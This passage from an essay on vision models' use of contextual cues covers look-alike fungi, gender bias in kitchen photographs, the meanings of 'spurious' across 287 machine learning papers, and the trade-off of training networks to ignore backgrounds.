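One compromise is to let context settle doubtful cases but never override clear evidence from the object. The formula for graded cues already comes close to this if the odds are right, but they may be badly wrong for rare combinations. If a model's training set has 10,000 images of beaches and none of them includes a cow, the model may treat a beach as strong enough evidence against a cow to outweigh a view that favours "cow" by 99 to 1. A limit on what context can override would protect against that.

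Such a limit would matter only if models get answers wrong despite having the evidence to get them right. Bersch and colleagues' "found but lost" cases suggest that this sometimes happens. In 98.7 per cent of these cases, the right category was still among the network's five best guesses. However, the researchers haven't shown that the background caused the final error.

Look-alike fungi are a problem for this compromise, because a sharp photograph may show every detail of the cap and still not distinguish two species that the tree does distinguish. "Clear evidence" therefore has to mean evidence that separates the candidate species rather than a sharp photograph. To apply the limit, a model needs a good estimate of how strongly the object's appearance favours one species over another, and that estimate can also be wrong.

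### What people would accept

Suppose that 90 per cent of the people in a collection of kitchen photographs are women, and a model has to guess the gender of someone whose face and figure are hidden. If it always answers "woman", it is right 90 per cent of the time but wrong about every man. Even if the kitchen setting is a stable cue and the best evidence available, all the errors fall on one group, and average accuracy does not show this.

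Accuracy wouldn't settle whether using context is legitimate, even if errors were evenly distributed. Bell and Wang discuss image generators that show nurses as women and chief executives as men. Most nurses are women and most heads of large American companies are men, but critics can still fairly object that the images reinforce a stereotype.

However, what people would accept is a poor general test for using context. People disagree, and they often make the same guesses themselves, as the annotators did with snowboarders. Geirhos and colleagues note that in medicine the aim may be to improve on human judgment instead of copying it. Using gender as a cue also doesn't always do much harm. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, 95 per cent of the pictures of blond people show women, and models trained to recognise hair colour tend to use gender as a cue. Bell and Wang think this is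 unlikely to do much harm through stereotyping. In the kitchen case, a sensible test is whether the people affected by the errors could reasonably object, and a cue can fail this test even if it passes all the others.

### The meanings of "spurious"

A network that Bell and Wang describe learned to detect pneumonia partly from a metal token that technicians place on the patient, in the corner of the X-ray image. The token's position differed between hospitals, and so did the rate of pneumonia. One critic might object that the token is irrelevant to the disease, another that the cue will fail at a new hospital. Others might say that no doctor would diagnose pneumonia that way, or that patients could come to harm. Bell and Wang found all four complaints under the name "spurious" when they reviewed 287 machine learning papers. Some papers used more than one. The last column applies each meaning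 to grass as evidence of a cow:

| Why the correlation is spurious | Papers | Is grass spurious? |
|---|---|---|
| It won't hold on new data | 126 (44%) | Depends on where the model is used |
| It isn't relevant to the task | 104 (36%) | Yes, if the task is to recognise the animal itself |
| It can do harm | 80 (28%) | Only if the errors hurt somebody |
| A person wouldn't use it | 53 (18%) | No, people use scenes too |
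| It isn't causal | 12 (4%) | Depends on what counts as a cause of the label |

Only 4 per cent of the papers used "spurious" in its statistical sense. Formal definitions don't always help. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, starts with the statistical meaning but then defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. Taken literally, this definition excludes grass, which is a problem precisely because it does predict cows. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) separates two conditions that such definitions combine. The first is that a feature shouldn't carry information about the label by itself, and the second is that changing the feature shouldn't change the label. In most collections, grass fails the first condition but meets the second, since a cow moved to a beach is still a cow. The paper describes this combination as especially worrying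 because correlations without a causal basis often don't carry over to other data.

### Where the disagreement is real

Much of the dispute between researchers who warn about shortcuts and those who value context is about terminology. Torralba's *Contextual Priming for Object Detection* uses the correlation between simple features of the whole scene and the objects in it to predict which objects are likely, where they will be and how large, so that a detector doesn't have to search the whole image. Geirhos and colleagues would call the same correlation a shortcut opportunity. By their definition, however, a rule is a shortcut only if it fails on different images, so using an animal's habitat as a cue is not a shortcut if it keeps working on those images.

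They also say that recognising an object means combining several attributes, and they object to rules that substitute one attribute for the whole object. Bomatter and colleagues, from Gabriel Kreiman's group, built a model that partly meets this objection by processing the object and its context separately before combining them.

Bell and Wang's view is compatible with that of Arjovsky and colleagues, although it seems to contradict theirs more directly. Bell and Wang argue that whether a correlation is spurious depends on what the researcher expects of the model, while Arjovsky and colleagues treat it as something to test for in data. People have to decide which settings matter, but once they have, whether a cue is stable across them is a factual question.

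A disagreement of substance concerns what to do before anyone knows how reliable the context will be. Training a network to ignore backgrounds is a kind of insurance. In the first two-cue example, it costs 10 points if q stays at 90 per cent and saves 70 if q falls to 10. If the fall has probability r, ignoring the context pays on average when

70r > 10(1 − r), or r > 1/8

For the model that uses context only when the object is blurred, the loss and the gain are both 16 points, so r would have to exceed one half. Janouskova and colleagues think this safeguard is unnecessary because a model can keep both predictions. Whether they are right depends on how well models can judge when the object is clear, and in their own results on the dogs, models still misjudge this fairly often.

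Researchers also disagree about whether a correct answer based on the background counts as recognition. Geirhos and colleagues value a test score only as a measure of the underlying ability, so they care how the model reaches its answer. An engineer who builds a photo search may care only whether the answers are right on users' photographs. More experiments won't settle this disagreement, because the two want the model for different purposes.
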